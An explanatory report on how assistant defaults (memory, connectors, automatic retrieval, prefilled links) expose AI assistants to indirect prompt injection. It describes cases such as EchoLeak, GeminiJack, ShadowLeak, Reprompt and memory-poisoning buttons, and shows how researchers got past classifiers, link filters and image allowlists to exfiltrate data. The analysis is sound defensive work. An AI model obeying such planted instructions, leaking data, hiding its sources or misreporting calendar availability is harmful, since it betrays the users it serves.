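# Product defaults that widen what an AI assistant reads, and the risks they create

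## What settles what an AI assistant reads?

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks such as searching, booking and replying to email. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot are examples. Each runs on a large language model, a system that receives text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The text the model receives for a given answer is called its context, and the model can draw only on that and what it learned in training.

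The user writes only a small part of what an AI assistant reads. Assistants also fetch emails, files, web pages and calendar entries, and what they fetch depends heavily on defaults. A default is the state of a setting, or the action a product takes, when nobody has made a choice. Strangers write some of the fetched material, and an assistant may follow instructions they put in it.

### From question to answer

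Suppose someone types "What is on for Thursday?" into an assistant at work. The product puts the question into the context along with instructions its maker wrote in advance, on matters such as tone, forbidden topics and the available tools. It may also add stored memory, which consists of notes from earlier conversations. Memory is on by default for Claude's free users and individual subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. A deadline the user mentioned last month could therefore be in the context before the assistant looks anything up.

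None of this shows what is on for Thursday, so the product turns to connected accounts. It reaches them through connectors, which let an assistant read, and sometimes write to, another service such as a mailbox or a file store. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot takes the user's prompt, searches the work data that the user has permission to open, and adds what it finds to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the language model, which writes the answer. The search covers emails, chats and documents, so a question about Thursday could bring in the text of a meeting invitation, an agenda and an email that proposes a different time. An assistant can also read from the web. If the user pastes in a link to an article, Claude loads the entire article into the context, according to Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search*.

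An assistant can read connected sources without the user naming them. When OpenAI linked ChatGPT to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts in 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would "automatically reference them when relevant" once a user had enabled them (quoted in BetaNews, *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts*).

An assistant can have access to a mailbox without reading it. Here, an assistant reads a message only when the product places that message in its context. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes how Gemini can draw on a user's Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive without the user supplying anything by hand. If an administrator turns Drive off as a source, Gemini stops searching Drive on its own but still consults any Drive file the user adds to a request. Gemini has much the same access either way, but the setting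 determines whether the user or the product picks the files.

### Instructions in other people's text

Some of the material about Thursday is probably untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user or the product's operator could have written or altered. Anyone who knows an email address can send a message or an invitation to it.

Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, harmlessly demonstrated what such text can do by adding a line to his LinkedIn profile that asked any language model reading it to include a recipe for flan in its message. NDTV reported that he then received a recruiter's message with a job opportunity and a full flan recipe. This is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an assistant reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if they came from the user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the broader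 term "prompt injection" in 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), a paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, introduced the indirect kind. The attacker never types anything into the victim's chat. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* describes one of the researchers' examples, the Wikipedia page on Albert Einstein, which a chatbot may load when somebody asks about him.

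An AI assistant cannot distinguish its user's request from a line in someone's profile. Older software had a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely overcame this by passing such input separately, as a value that the database engine never interprets as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no equivalent place to put such a barrier. He points out that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

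Makers label the parts of the context with markers that identify the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. But these labels are also text. They go into the same sequence as everything else, and the same layers of the model process it all, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the labels matter inside the model. They trained classifiers on the model's internal activity as it read identical passages wrapped in different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening in which they had labelled every word as the user's. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers assigned an average probability of 85 percent to the model's reasoning and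 only 2 percent to the user's words, so style outweighed the label. These figures come from a single small model, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. The result suggests that an instruction on a web page can acquire the user's authority because it sounds like something a user would write.

Complete prevention of these attacks looks unlikely with current model designs. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible where a model represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space and nothing outside the model enforces a separation. The theorem does not establish how often attacks succeed, and partial measures do help. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful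 engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

Injection attacks on current products have had mixed results. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, reports a test that Anthropic commissioned in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its recent models in Claude Code, a programming assistant. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a successful attack on the same product. An assistant can read a page that contains an injection and carry on with its task. Wider reading will bring in more untrusted content, but how much harm results has to be tested separately.

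### What an attacker needs to steal data

A flan recipe costs nobody anything. For an injection to steal information, three conditions have to hold together, which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out as follows:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It is exposed to untrusted content.
- It has some way to communicate with the outside world, here called an outbound channel.

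This kind of theft requires private data to steal, untrusted content to carry the attacker's instructions, and an outbound channel to send the data out. A mailbox supplies the first two, because it holds the user's secrets and accepts mail from anybody. Even loading an image can provide the third, because the app requests the image from a web address, and that address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the server. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft by mid-2025, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the flaw became known as EchoLeak. The makers promptly fixed most of the flaws, usually by closing the outbound channel.

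Other harms require fewer conditions. Untrusted content alone is enough in an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), where a user asks for help finding an apartment and hidden text in one listing leads the assistant to recommend it regardless of the user's criteria. An injection that deletes files requires the assistant to have permission to change them, but it doesn't need an outbound channel.

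A user can meet all three of Willison's conditions without choosing any of them. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack that Oasis Security researchers demonstrated on an ordinary Claude session with no connectors. Conversation history and memory supplied the private data. The untrusted content arrived in a prefilled link, which opens an assistant with a prompt already written in the link's address, and part of that prompt was invisible in the text box. The outbound channel was one of Anthropic's own services, which Claude's built-in tool for running code could reach. The victim had to open the link and press Enter. Oasis has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for controlling what AI agents can access. Anthropic has fixed the injection flaw, but the capabilities that made the theft possible all came with the product.

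The email program Superhuman is a plainer case, because the user only makes an ordinary request. They ask the program's AI to summarise recent mail, and an injection in one of the messages makes it send the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's online form. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* traces the leak to a rule in the product that allowed images to load from a Google address. Few users would have known that this rule existed. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

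OpenAI now offers an optional setting that restricts outbound channels. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes it as not intended for everyone, since it disables or limits useful features such as live web browsing. Willison reasonably infers that ChatGPT does not, by default, robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

### Kinds of default, and who sets them

Three kinds of default do the most to widen what an assistant reads. They differ in how much the user still has to ask for.

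With automatic retrieval, the user writes the request, and the product searches for and loads content the user has not named. The question about Thursday is an example.

A one-click action is a button or link that starts a task without the user writing a request. A typical example is a button that summarises the page on screen. The product's developers wrote the request in advance, and the page supplies the content. Prefilled links are also one-click actions, but anyone can write them.

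Suggested prompts leave the user a little more to do, since the product proposes a request and the user accepts it with a tap. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes Copilot Chat as starting when a user selects a prewritten prompt or writes one. A product that proposes requests has some influence over how broad they are, which can affect security. OpenAI warns that a very broad instruction, such as telling an agent to review all one's emails and do whatever is needed, makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model.

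The product's maker, the administrator of a workplace account and the individual user can all influence these settings, though seldom equally. For example, Anthropic turns Claude's memory on by default for consumers, who can turn it off. In organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans, administrators decide whether memory is available, and if it is, it stays off for each employee until that employee turns it on.

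Other makers divide the decision differently. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, Microsoft turns on Copilot's access to work data for anyone with the relevant licence and gives users a button to turn it off. Google lets administrators switch off individual data sources but recommends keeping them all on. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that many connectors in ChatGPT's Business plan are on by default, although an employee may still have to sign in to the outside account before the connector works.

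Even an opt-in feature can contain further defaults. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) announced a feature that draws on Gmail, Photos and other Google services for people who choose to connect them, which they can do "with a single tap". Users who have connected them can turn the feature off during a conversation, but it is on again when they start the next one, as Google notes in its help pages.

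### Obeying strangers and reading too much

An assistant that reads widely also creates a privacy risk, even without an attacker. It may store a health problem the user would rather not have saved, or pass personal details to another company. Anthropic keeps Claude from saving sensitive topics such as health and religion to memory unless the user allows it. OpenAI may use information from a connected account to inform web searches and, for consumers who leave the relevant setting on, to train its models. These risks involve what a company does with the user's own data, but the main concern here is that an assistant will follow instructions in text written by strangers.

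The two risks overlap, since an injection can steal only what the assistant can reach, but a safeguard against one may do little about the other. Lockdown Mode restricts how an attacker could extract data but doesn't change memory or the use of conversations for training. Microsoft and Google both stress that their assistants draw only on workplace content that the user has permission to see. This helps keep one employee's confidential files out of another's answers, but it doesn't protect against an injection that arrives by email, because the user has permission to open the stranger's message.

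## How does automatic retrieval bring strangers' text to the assistant?

To answer "What is on for Thursday?", an assistant needs a few passages from a mailbox and a file store that may hold tens of thousands of passages. The product searches for the relevant ones and adds them to the context. Microsoft calls this grounding, but the general name is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025) that without this step, a language model typically fails on questions about a company's private information because its training data did not include it.

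### How a passage gets into the context

Text reaches the model only if the user's account can open it, the product makes it searchable, the search ranks it as relevant, and the product loads it. Defaults at each step affect how much text gets through.

Connections and permissions determine what the account can open. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Permissions don't depend on who wrote an item, so the account can open a stranger's email, as well as another company's document once someone shares it with the user. A narrower default could exclude mail from external senders or files from outside the organisation.

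The choice of connected services also affects what the assistant can read. OpenAI turns on a selected set of apps by default in new Enterprise and Edu workspaces, and administrators can change the selection. Web search, where it is on, lets the assistant reach public web pages too. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, some connected sources restrict web access.

Strangers can also write into records that look like the user's own. In *The Trifecta*, researchers at the security company Tenable describe using a browser trick to plant a query in a victim's search history, which Gemini later read to personalise its answers.

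The second step is indexing, in which a product prepares a searchable catalogue of content in advance. According to OpenAI, connecting Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Drive to ChatGPT in the ordinary way does not automatically create a personal index. A workspace administrator can, however, have ChatGPT index a source such as Google Drive and can choose which content to include. Ordinary connections and indexes have separate controls. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that restricting an app's direct actions does not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from an indexed copy.

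Next, the product ranks the searchable passages by relevance to the question. Many systems do this with embeddings. An embedding model converts a passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The product converts the question in the same way and compares the two. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for a question vector q and a passage vector p is

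cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The highest-scoring passages go forward.

The retrieval score measures how closely a passage resembles the query and contains no information about the author. If a product loads the ten best matches, a stranger's passage gets in by outscoring the tenth-best genuine one. This is easiest on subjects the organisation has written little about. A product would need a separate rule to mark down or remove outsiders' text when it ranks passages.

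Finally, the product loads the passages into the context, and a default setting determines whether it asks the user first. ChatGPT has up to four permission levels for connected apps. "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads anything from the app. "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires approval for changes. "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically, and "Allow all actions", which only some apps and accounts offer, removes the approval prompts.

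The low-risk level applies unless someone chooses another. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need review include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase. Reading a message is not among them, so ChatGPT probably reads most connected content without asking first. But OpenAI also says that an action may need review if it can expose sensitive information.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, built EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that exploited this whole process. The public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

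The attacker in this scenario has no account at the victim's organisation and cannot query Copilot. They can only send an email. The victim is an employee who occasionally uses Copilot for normal work, such as summarising recent mail or finding information about a project. Reddy and Gujral assume that the organisation has the usual spam filters and that the message gets past them because it contains only text and no malware.

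An attacker emails an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the mailbox and the organisation's internal files together. If the email ranks high enough, Copilot loads it into the context alongside confidential documents. The email contains instructions to find the most sensitive information in the context and write it into the web address of an image. Copilot includes that image in its answer. The employee's chat window automatically tries to load the image, and the request sends the information to the attacker's server.

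Microsoft had safeguards against several parts of this, and the researchers got around each of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It missed a less common way of writing the same links.
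- The browser would load images only from a list of approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so it passed the data on.
- Copilot normally refers to the sources it has used. Instructions in the email stopped it from mentioning the email, and the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

The classifier's failure is the hardest to fix. Emails are full of requests, and Ravia argues that a message like this one is inherently difficult to distinguish from an ordinary instruction to a colleague. He adds that developers need good collections of real injections to train such classifiers, and these are scarce.

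#### What "zero-click" means

Ravia calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack, meaning the victim does not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. In one of the researchers' earlier versions, the victim had to click a link, and in another they had to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site. The route through Teams made both steps unnecessary.

The email does nothing until the victim asks Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the message. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim makes no mistake. This is a serious problem for organisations that rely on training staff to avoid suspicious messages, because an employee who leaves the email unopened is no safer.

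Automatic retrieval also sets EchoLeak apart from earlier demonstrations. Ravia writes that in those, either the user explicitly directed a chatbot to a malicious resource or the attacker could extract only very limited data. In EchoLeak, Copilot retrieved the malicious text automatically.

The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the chat, files it had fetched, and details such as the user's name and organisation. Much of that context depends on the user's question. If someone asks about a planned merger, Copilot fetches the merger documents, and the attack could leak them if the email is fetched too.

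#### Raising the odds of retrieval

A short email on one subject produces one vector, and the product retrieves it only for questions close to that vector. An attacker who does not know what the victim will ask therefore needs to cover more subjects. Ravia describes two ways to do this, which he calls "RAG spraying". The attacker can send many emails, or one very long email that the product splits into chunks, each with its own vector.

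The researchers first considered making the chunks differ by altering their spelling. They tested this on one of OpenAI's embedding models and found that random changes to a text's characters could reduce its cosine similarity to the original to 0.7, below the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". They expected a language model to still understand the altered text. But to spread the chunks evenly, they would have needed to know which embedding model Copilot used, and Microsoft does not publish the details of its retrieval engine.

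They settled on a simpler method, an email with a series of sections, each presented as a guide to a common workplace subject such as onboarding or leave, and each containing the same instructions. Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear what share of an employee's ordinary questions would have triggered the attack. Still, the method shows that an attacker can compete for relevance much as a website competes for search ranking, without inside knowledge, by guessing what office workers ask about.

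#### The fix, and what came after it

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring and completed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. The researchers published their account on 11 June. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives two severity scores for the flaw on a ten-point scale, 9.3 (critical) and 7.5 (high).

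Nobody has reported a malicious use of EchoLeak, and Microsoft confirmed that it affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The attack worked on a real product, but the only people known to have carried it out were researchers whose company sells protection against such flaws.

Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft has begun stripping the less common links and embedded images out of external content. They also mention reports that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in certain contexts. But an optional restriction protects less than a default one, and later events suggest that Copilot could still retrieve outside mail.

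In December 2026 the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three further attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click chains that turn emails into data theft. In each attack, an unopened email takes effect when the user makes an ordinary request, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft had documented that its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed.

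Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has products to sell, but its results support a narrower version of that complaint. Microsoft had closed the routes EchoLeak used to send data out, but more than a year later, at least in the set-up Cato tested, an outsider's email could still enter Copilot's context alongside internal files, and the researchers found new ways to get data out.

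### GeminiJack

Google's workplace assistant had a similar flaw, which is some evidence that the problem lies in the general design. Researchers at Noma Security discovered the flaw, which they named GeminiJack, in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. It affected Gemini Enterprise, a set of AI tools that can search a company's Gmail, Calendar and Docs, and Vertex AI Search, a platform companies use to build their own search systems.

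The attacker planted instructions in an ordinary item and waited for an employee to run a search that retrieved it. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* quotes Noma's report as calling the method "as simple as a shared Google Doc". A calendar invitation or an email would also work. Noma uses "zero-click" in the same sense as Aim Labs. The victim's routine search sets off the attack, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*.

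Unlike the sender of an email, the owner of a Google Doc can edit the text after sharing it, so a file that was harmless when a colleague checked it may contain an injection by the time the assistant retrieves it.

Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, writes that the GeminiJack flaw affected millions of users, presumably meaning that millions had access to a vulnerable product. The OECD entry *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classifies the case as a hazard, a category for plausible harm, because researchers found the flaw and Google fixed it before any harm occurred.

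### Assistants that consult personal accounts

Asking an assistant about your calendar can make it read text written by a stranger. Researchers hid instructions in the titles of Google Calendar invitations and sent them to a victim. When the victim asked Gemini something like "What are my calendar events today?", Gemini loaded the events and followed the hidden instructions. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports that the researchers could steal emails and control smart-home devices this way. Google says it has fixed the bug.

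Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites* describes another version, which Miggo Security found later. When the victim asks Gemini whether they are free at a certain time, Gemini follows instructions in an invitation and creates a new meeting containing private information, which anyone who can see the meeting can read. It then tells the victim that the slot is free. A filter on links and images would not block this leak, because the information leaves through an ordinary calendar function.

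An attacker needs very little luck with either of these. The assistant had to retrieve EchoLeak's email from among everything else in the mailbox and file store, but a question about today's events is likely to load all of them, so the attacker only has to pick the right day.

ChatGPT, too, can consult connected accounts that the user has not named. Under OpenAI's current instructions, users connect an app and then describe what they want. Naming the app or picking it from a menu is optional.

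Researchers at the security company Radware showed that an email could make ChatGPT extract data from a connected Gmail account. Their attack, ShadowLeak, targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT function that reads many sources to produce a report. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) explains that the email contained instructions in tiny or white-on-white text, which a person would overlook but the assistant would read. OpenAI received a report of the flaw on 18 June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

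### Reading before the user asks

In all of these cases, the attacker has to wait for the user to ask a question, but some features remove that wait. Where the option is available, OpenAI lets ChatGPT use information from connected apps to suggest prompts before the user has made any request. A suggestion can therefore draw on that morning's email even though the user has not asked ChatGPT to look at it. OpenAI's instructions explain how to turn these suggestions off, which implies that they are on by default. OpenAI does not specify how much of a mailbox ChatGPT reads to produce them.

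Automatic summaries go further, because they let strangers decide when the assistant runs and supply the text it reads. Eligible ChatGPT users can opt in by creating a task that runs whenever a new message arrives in Gmail or a Slack channel, and such a task might summarise each message. An attacker would not need RAG spraying against a task that covers every new email, because there is no ranking step to beat.

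OpenAI lets the user restrict a task to particular senders or subjects, and the task can access only what the connected account already allows. If the task reaches an action that requires approval, it pauses until the user has reviewed the action. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, these tasks are off by default. The sender restriction is the most useful of these limits against strangers, but the user has to think of adding it.

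### The case for automatic retrieval

The makers argue that automatic retrieval is convenient and improves answers. OpenAI said in its 2025 announcement, which BetaNews quotes, that automatic use makes it faster and easier to bring information into a conversation because users no longer select each source by hand. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) tells school administrators that access to the files and messages people already rely on lets ChatGPT give more relevant answers and complete tasks without making people switch between tools.

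People often ask an assistant a question because they don't know where the answer is. Someone who asks about Thursday may remember the calendar entry but have forgotten the email that proposes a different time. An assistant that searched only the sources its user named would miss the email and confidently give a wrong answer. If people had to say where to look, the assistant could answer fewer questions, and some of the most valuable ones would go unanswered.

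That argument supports a broad search, but not an equally broad one for every question. A question about the company's leave policy needs the company's own documents, and a stranger's email about leave can only make the answer worse. A question about a flight needs the airline's email, which comes from outside the company. EchoLeak worked partly because Copilot treated both kinds of question alike. Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating external messages from internal documents, and they accept that an assistant restricted this way might ignore some relevant information.

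### Would a narrower default have stopped these attacks?

Two narrower defaults come up repeatedly. A product could exclude outsiders' content from automatic retrieval, or consult a source only when the user names it. These defaults would probably affect the cases above quite differently.

| Case | Leave out outsiders' content | Consult a source only when named |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and ReLeak | Stops the attack as demonstrated | Stops it unless the user asks about email |
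| GeminiJack | Stops it if the rule also covers shared files and invitations | Stops it unless the user names the source that holds the injection |
| Gemini calendar invitations | Stops it, but hides genuine outside meetings | No effect, since the question is about the calendar |
| ShadowLeak | Stops it, but hides most personal mail | No effect if the user asks for research on their mailbox |
| Planted search history | Little effect, since the entry looks like the user's own | Probably stops it, since few people would name their search history |

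Excluding outsiders' content works best in the workplace cases, where a clear boundary separates colleagues from everyone else. It would still let in text from an attacker who had taken over a colleague's account, or a stranger's text that an employee had copied into an internal document. In a personal mailbox nearly everyone is an outsider, so the rule would remove most of what makes connecting the assistant useful.

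Requiring users to name a source mainly gives injections fewer chances to reach the assistant. The assistant would no longer load EchoLeak's email when an employee asks about leave, but it still would when one asks for a summary of recent mail. The amount of protection depends on how often people ask about their mail and how often an injection succeeds once the assistant reads it.

These injections arrived through mail, files, calendars and the search history, so turning off web search would not have blocked any of them. Turning it off is a sensible precaution against malicious web pages, but a user who did so and left the mailbox connected would still have been open to most of the attacks described here.

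As far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator configuration would have prevented the EchoLeak attack, short of doing without Copilot. Only Microsoft could have narrowed what Copilot retrieved.

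## What can one click make an assistant read or do?

The attacks on automatic retrieval worked only after the victim asked a suitable question. A one-click action supplies the question, and whoever wrote the question has some control over what the assistant looks for and what it does with the results.

With one click, a user can press a button that the product's maker provides (such as "Summarise this page"), follow a prefilled link that a stranger wrote, or approve a consent screen that connects an entire mailbox or file store. The effects of any of these can last for months.

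### A product's own summary button

Someone who presses a summary button sees the page and then its summary. The assistant receives the developers' request and the page's text, including any too small or faint for a person to notice. Any danger comes from the page, and its effect normally ends with the conversation unless the assistant saves something to memory.

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes an attack that the security company made public in May 2026. It uses a Firefox option that sends the current page to ChatGPT for a summary. The researchers edited the introductory page of a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They added a few lines telling the model to follow its summary with an account notice. ChatGPT correctly summarized the project, then warned of a new device on the user's account and gave a working link to a site the researchers had chosen.

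In another version, the warning contained a QR code. Scanning it with a phone bypasses the protections on the user's computer, such as a password manager that recognises the wrong website. The researchers also had ChatGPT display an image from a server they controlled. Each time the answer appeared, the server received the user's IP address and browser type, and the exact time. The attack worked equally well on an ordinary web page that the researchers had built.

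The image in ChatGPhish disclosed only technical details, and the attack took nothing from a mailbox or chat history. To get anything more valuable, an attacker would need the user to follow the link and, for example, type in a password. Some users probably would, because the warning appears in ChatGPT's own window and formatting, and nothing marks it as a stranger's text. Permiso adds that web pages don't pass through the filters that screen email.

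Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026. OpenAI could not reproduce it from the first report and eventually classed a second, more detailed report as a duplicate of an issue someone had already reported. Permiso's timeline ends on 29 May without a fix.

### Links that write the user's request

A prefilled link can appear anywhere an ordinary link can. Anthropic suggests sensible uses for links that open Claude Code, such as putting one in a monitoring alert to open a prompt for investigating the fault.

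The user sees the link's text or a button, while the prompt is in the web address, which most people never inspect. The assistant receives that prompt as the user's own message. This gives a prefilled link an advantage over an injection in an email, which the product can identify as coming from outside and then screen or label as untrusted.

Some websites offer a button marked "Summarize with AI", which is a link prefilled with a prompt the website wrote. The button looks much like a product's own summary button.

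#### Companies that want to be remembered

In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of what some of these buttons contain. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, written to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

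A typical prompt told the assistant to summarize an article and then remember the company as a trusted source. Some described the company as the leading source on a whole subject, such as cryptocurrency. The most aggressive prompts put complete advertising copy, including product features and selling points, into the assistant's memory.

All 31 companies were legitimate businesses. They came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, in particular a package called CiteMET that lets a website easily add such buttons. Its promoters advertise it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a website to rank higher in search results.

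The study counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether anyone later received worse advice. Microsoft says the effects varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported.

Microsoft also suggests that the technique is already widespread, but its numbers aren't enough to show that. There is no count of harmless summary buttons to compare with the 50 prompts, and links in email may differ from those on the open web. Every prompt contained an instruction to remember something, but the researchers were looking for such prompts. The study does show that ordinary companies are using the technique, whereas only researchers are known to have carried out most of the attacks described so far.

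#### How one such link might work

Suppose Ana is reading an article about home insurance on the website of Pellow, a fictional insurer. A button below the headline is labeled "Summarize with AI".

1. Ana clicks the button. It opens her usual assistant in a new tab, where she is already signed in.
2. The link's address contains a prompt with two requests. The first is for a summary of the article. The second tells the assistant to remember Pellow as a trusted source on insurance.
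3. Some assistants run the prompt immediately. Others put it in the text box, where Ana can read it before she presses Enter.
4. The assistant loads the article, writes a good summary and saves a note about Pellow.
5. Three weeks later, Ana asks which insurers she should compare. The product adds her saved notes to the context, and the assistant puts Pellow first.

By then Ana may not remember the article, and nothing in the answer would lead her to check her memory settings. The note looks like a preference she expressed herself.

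The attempt could fail at several points. The assistant might decline to save the note, or it might save the note and still give a balanced answer. Microsoft demonstrated the saving step with a fictional website, which then appeared in an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. For the effect on later answers, Microsoft offers only hypothetical examples, such as a business owner whose assistant plays down the risks of cryptocurrency. These are plausible, but how strongly one saved sentence affects later recommendations has not been measured.

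#### How long the effect lasts

A note saved to an assistant's memory can outlast the conversation by months or years. *CoSnitch* (2026), a report from the data security software vendor Varonis, found that memory entries in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, never expire. Signing out doesn't remove them, and neither does changing the password, a usual first step after a suspected break-in. The user has to find the entry in the settings and delete it.

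The Varonis researchers planted a memory entry without using a prefilled link. They hid instructions in a web page and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and saved the attacker's text to memory. In one example, the planted text described a known software flaw as posing no risk, which could matter a lot to someone who relies on Copilot for security advice.

Microsoft released fixes for the CoSnitch flaws on 18 August 2026. A fix that prevents new entries may not remove old ones, so people who have used these buttons have some reason to review their saved memories, as Microsoft recommends.

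### When the link runs at once

An unearned recommendation is a fairly mild harm. Attackers can also use links to steal data, as researchers have shown on several products that ran a prefilled prompt as soon as the page opened.

#### Reprompt

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal that began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site. Copilot then ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's signed-in session, as if the victim had typed and submitted it.

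The prompt led Copilot to request a web address on the attacker's server, with personal information written into the address. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from only the first such request, so the researchers got around it by having Copilot do everything twice. The server's replies contained further instructions, so the attacker could use each answer to decide what to ask for next. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed those later requests. The theft continued even if the victim closed the tab.

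In the demonstration, the researchers had Copilot send the victim's username, location and a summary of their last conversation. They say an attacker could also have asked about holiday plans or the files the victim had opened that day. The attack required no connectors and, unlike EchoLeak, did not depend on the victim asking Copilot anything. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) dates Microsoft's fix to January 2026. The attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version.

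#### SearchLeak

Five months later, the same company's *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) reported a similar flaw in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version. This function finds emails, meetings and files across an organisation. Links to this function were meant to carry search terms, but Copilot also followed instructions in them.

One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned any code in an answer into plain text, but only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which passed the data on to the attacker's server, much as a Teams service had done in EchoLeak.

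The demonstration extracted an email subject line, which can be valuable because many services put login codes there. An attacker could also have reached much more data, including the text of emails, calendar entries and stored files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

The Varonis researchers say they were surprised that the technique worked on the workplace product, where they had expected stronger protection. Its success there suggests that Microsoft did not check every other place where a link could carry a prompt after fixing one product.

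#### Claude Desktop

Links can also make an assistant change things. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a flaw in Anthropic's desktop application, which used to send a prefilled prompt as soon as the user clicked a link. With nothing connected to the application, the researchers could extract the user's earlier conversations the same way as in Claudy Day.

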